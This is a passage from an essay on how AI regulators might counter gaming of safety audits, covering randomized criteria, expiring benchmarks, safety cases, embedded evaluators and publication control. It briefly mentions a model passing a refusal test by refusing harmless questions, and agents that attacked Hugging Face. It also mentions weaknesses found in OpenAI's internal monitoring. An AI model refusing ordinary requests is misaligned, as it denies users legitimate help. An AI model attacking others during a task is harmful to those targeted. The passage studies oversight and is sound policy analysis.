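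Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of the historical data found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. Bevan and Hood argue that if the monitoring had used a published threshold at the time, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

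An AI regulator could publish 40 criteria and draw 10 of them at random for each audit. A developer that neglected one criterion would have a 75% chance of escaping notice, but one that neglected four would have only a 30% chance. This would cost the auditor about as much as a fixed list of ten and give the developer a reason to attend to all 40. Work outside the 40 would still go unscored. The regulator would also have to quadruple the penalty for each failure to keep the same average deterrent. One developer might pay the penalty while another with identical faults passed.

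Bevan and Hood did not test their proposal, and they expect it to reduce gaming but not end it. They also want inspectors to visit in person, partly because staff talk to them. According to research they cite, inspectors who visited nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely left without a useful tip from a member of staff. Staff in the Bristol heart surgery unit were distressed by what was happening, and a visitor might have learned of it before the statistics showed a problem.

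### Expiry dates

Even a test with a secret part may stop measuring what it should. Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to include a sunset clause, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to. The history of coding tests supports this proposal. SWE-bench Verified lasted from 2024 to 2026, and OpenAI's recommendation of a replacement lasted only five months, so a five-year expiry date would have been too late for either.

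Showing that a test still works is harder. A regulator could check whether models with higher refusal scores cause less harm after release. But with only eight models to compare, even a correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance. Information about harm is also scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release remain underdeveloped.

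Replacing expired tests with new criteria breaks the comparison with earlier years, as has already happened with the transparency index. Running the old and new tests side by side for a year would preserve the comparison but cost more. Developers should not decide when a test expires, because one with a falling score would have a reason to argue that the test was out of date.

Individual findings can expire as well. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For example, a finding about refusals might expire when the developer substantially retrains the model. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour.

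Gasser and colleagues also recommend using several measures that limit one another. The refusal item badly needs a second measure. If a model also had to answer 95% of a set of harmless questions, including the nurse's question about safe doses, it could no longer pass by refusing everything. Adding this requirement would take little work, and it would be useful even if the rest of the checklist stayed the same.

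### Common procedures and inspected auditors

Brundage and colleagues would standardise how an audit runs while leaving much of its content to the auditor. Every auditor might have to examine misuse and report the results in the same format, but could choose the tests and widen the inquiry when something looked wrong. An auditor who heard that a developer had stopped testing long conversations could investigate without waiting for a regulator to add an item to the list.

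This freedom brings back the problem of inspectors disagreeing about the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. This body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation.

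There is some indirect evidence that repeating auditors' work improves it. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest when engineers repeated their readings, although their pay changed too. Food inspectors in King County became more consistent after visiting restaurants together. Michael Power criticizes ordinary audits for checking records instead of what the records describe, and the same criticism would apply to a body that only read the auditors' files. Repeating even a tenth of the tests would cost more than reading the files, but it would reveal more.

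### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A safety case shifts the work from the auditor to the developer, which has to argue that its system is safe. The developer of the invented model would have to explain how the model might help someone cause serious harm, why its refusals and monitoring would prevent this, and what would happen if the refusals failed. In principle this counters both gaming and narrowing, because a high score on one test isn't enough and a reviewer can ask about any risk the developer left out.

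Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, which no finite set of tests can prove. The supporting research may also be weak. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample was small, and Navaie classified the papers alone.

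The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the fleet. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise that missed the fire hazard. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

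This could happen without anyone manipulating a score, because the authors started from the conclusion and collected documents to support it. That is a particular risk when a company writes the case for its own product. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer was already known.

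A critical reader can find faults that a fixed checklist would miss. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report resembles a safety case, and METR decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic would still have passed a checklist item that required it to publish a risk report. But METR's verdict is a judgement, and another qualified reviewer might have accepted the argument.

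### Evaluators who work inside the company

Reviewers of a safety case mostly see what the company has written down. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access to the company, could also see what its staff do between audits, which gives a more direct view of narrowing than any of the other remedies. If a manager moved all ten people from testing long conversations to testing single requests, the evaluator would have a good chance of noticing.

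Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partner six days later. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

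In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

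| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 are more limited. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has selected and authorised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out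 that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

The evaluators' independence is also unclear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a public letter in which more than 100 AI researchers said evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. But Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work, though it says pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. Critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

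The evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts them with the rotating teams of examiners who work inside large banks.

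CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The two researchers found several new weaknesses in its internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The pilot supports the claim that inside access reveals faults, even when the team is tiny. We don't know whether such access also discourages gaming or narrowing, because nobody has compared companies with and without embedded evaluators.

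### Who controls publication

An evaluator may find a serious problem and still be unable to tell anyone. Amodei had promised that outsiders could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. This is hard to resolve because information about how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the model's risks.

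Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

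The latest terms give evaluators more freedom than earlier ones did. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the three-week pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

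OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold the evidence behind the finding. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers would not be able to judge how much the missing evidence mattered.

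A company can still influence evaluators who have the right to publish. METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. They then edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said the edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators had affected what they wrote and redacted.

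An opinion article in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and recording the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would take the final decision away from the company, but it would not stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. To prevent that, a law would have to guarantee evaluators access, as California's proposals of November 2026 would.

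### A fixed floor and a varying part

| Remedy | Problem it best addresses | Evidence | New problem it could create | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Training on a known test | Strong for detecting inflated scores, as in Chicago's retests | Sets of unequal difficulty | Writing and protecting questions |
| Criteria drawn by lot | Gaming, and narrowing within the list | Argument only | Luck decides which faults come to light | Preparing for a longer list |
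| Expiry dates | Tests that lose their meaning | Two coding tests that failed quickly | Broken comparisons between years | Running old and new tests together |
| Auditor discretion, with inspection of auditors | Gaming and narrowing | Indirect, from Gujarat and King County | Inconsistent verdicts | Repeating some of the auditors' work |
| Safety cases | Risks missing from the list | Mixed, with Nimrod as a warning | Arguments written to fit a conclusion | Time of expert reviewers |
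| Embedded evaluators | Narrowing and selective reporting | A short pilot that found faults | Dependence on the company's goodwill | Permanent teams of specialists |

These weaknesses differ enough that a regulator could sensibly combine several remedies. One design has a fixed set of minimum requirements, which every developer knows and must meet, and a part that varies between audits. The fixed part suits requirements that remain useful when everyone knows them, such as publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents on time. The varying part could include 200 new requests and an inquiry into a subject the auditor chooses.

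One objection is that the varying part brings back the inconsistency that fixed lists are meant to prevent. For the fresh requests, the auditor can calculate how much of this is due to chance. With 200 requests and a pass mark of 95%, a model that would refuse 96% of all such requests still fails nearly one audit in five. Lowering the pass mark to 92% reduces that to less than 1%, but a model that would refuse only 90% then passes about one time in five. Using more requests reduces both kinds of error. The regulator should also draw every developer's requests from the same bank, with the same mix of subjects.

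The auditor's own inquiry is harder to make consistent, but a scoring guide may help. When Navaie applied one to eight alignment papers, the reported agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, eight papers is a small sample, and a paper is much easier to judge than a company. Auditors could also compare difficult cases regularly, as King County's inspectors did.

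The regulator could make the inquiry advisory so that inconsistent findings did less harm, but developers could then ignore it and prepare only for the fixed minimum checks. A better compromise would be to let a serious finding block a certificate only after a second auditor had independently examined the same evidence and agreed. Most audits would still need only one auditor, and no developer would be denied a certificate because of one person's judgement.
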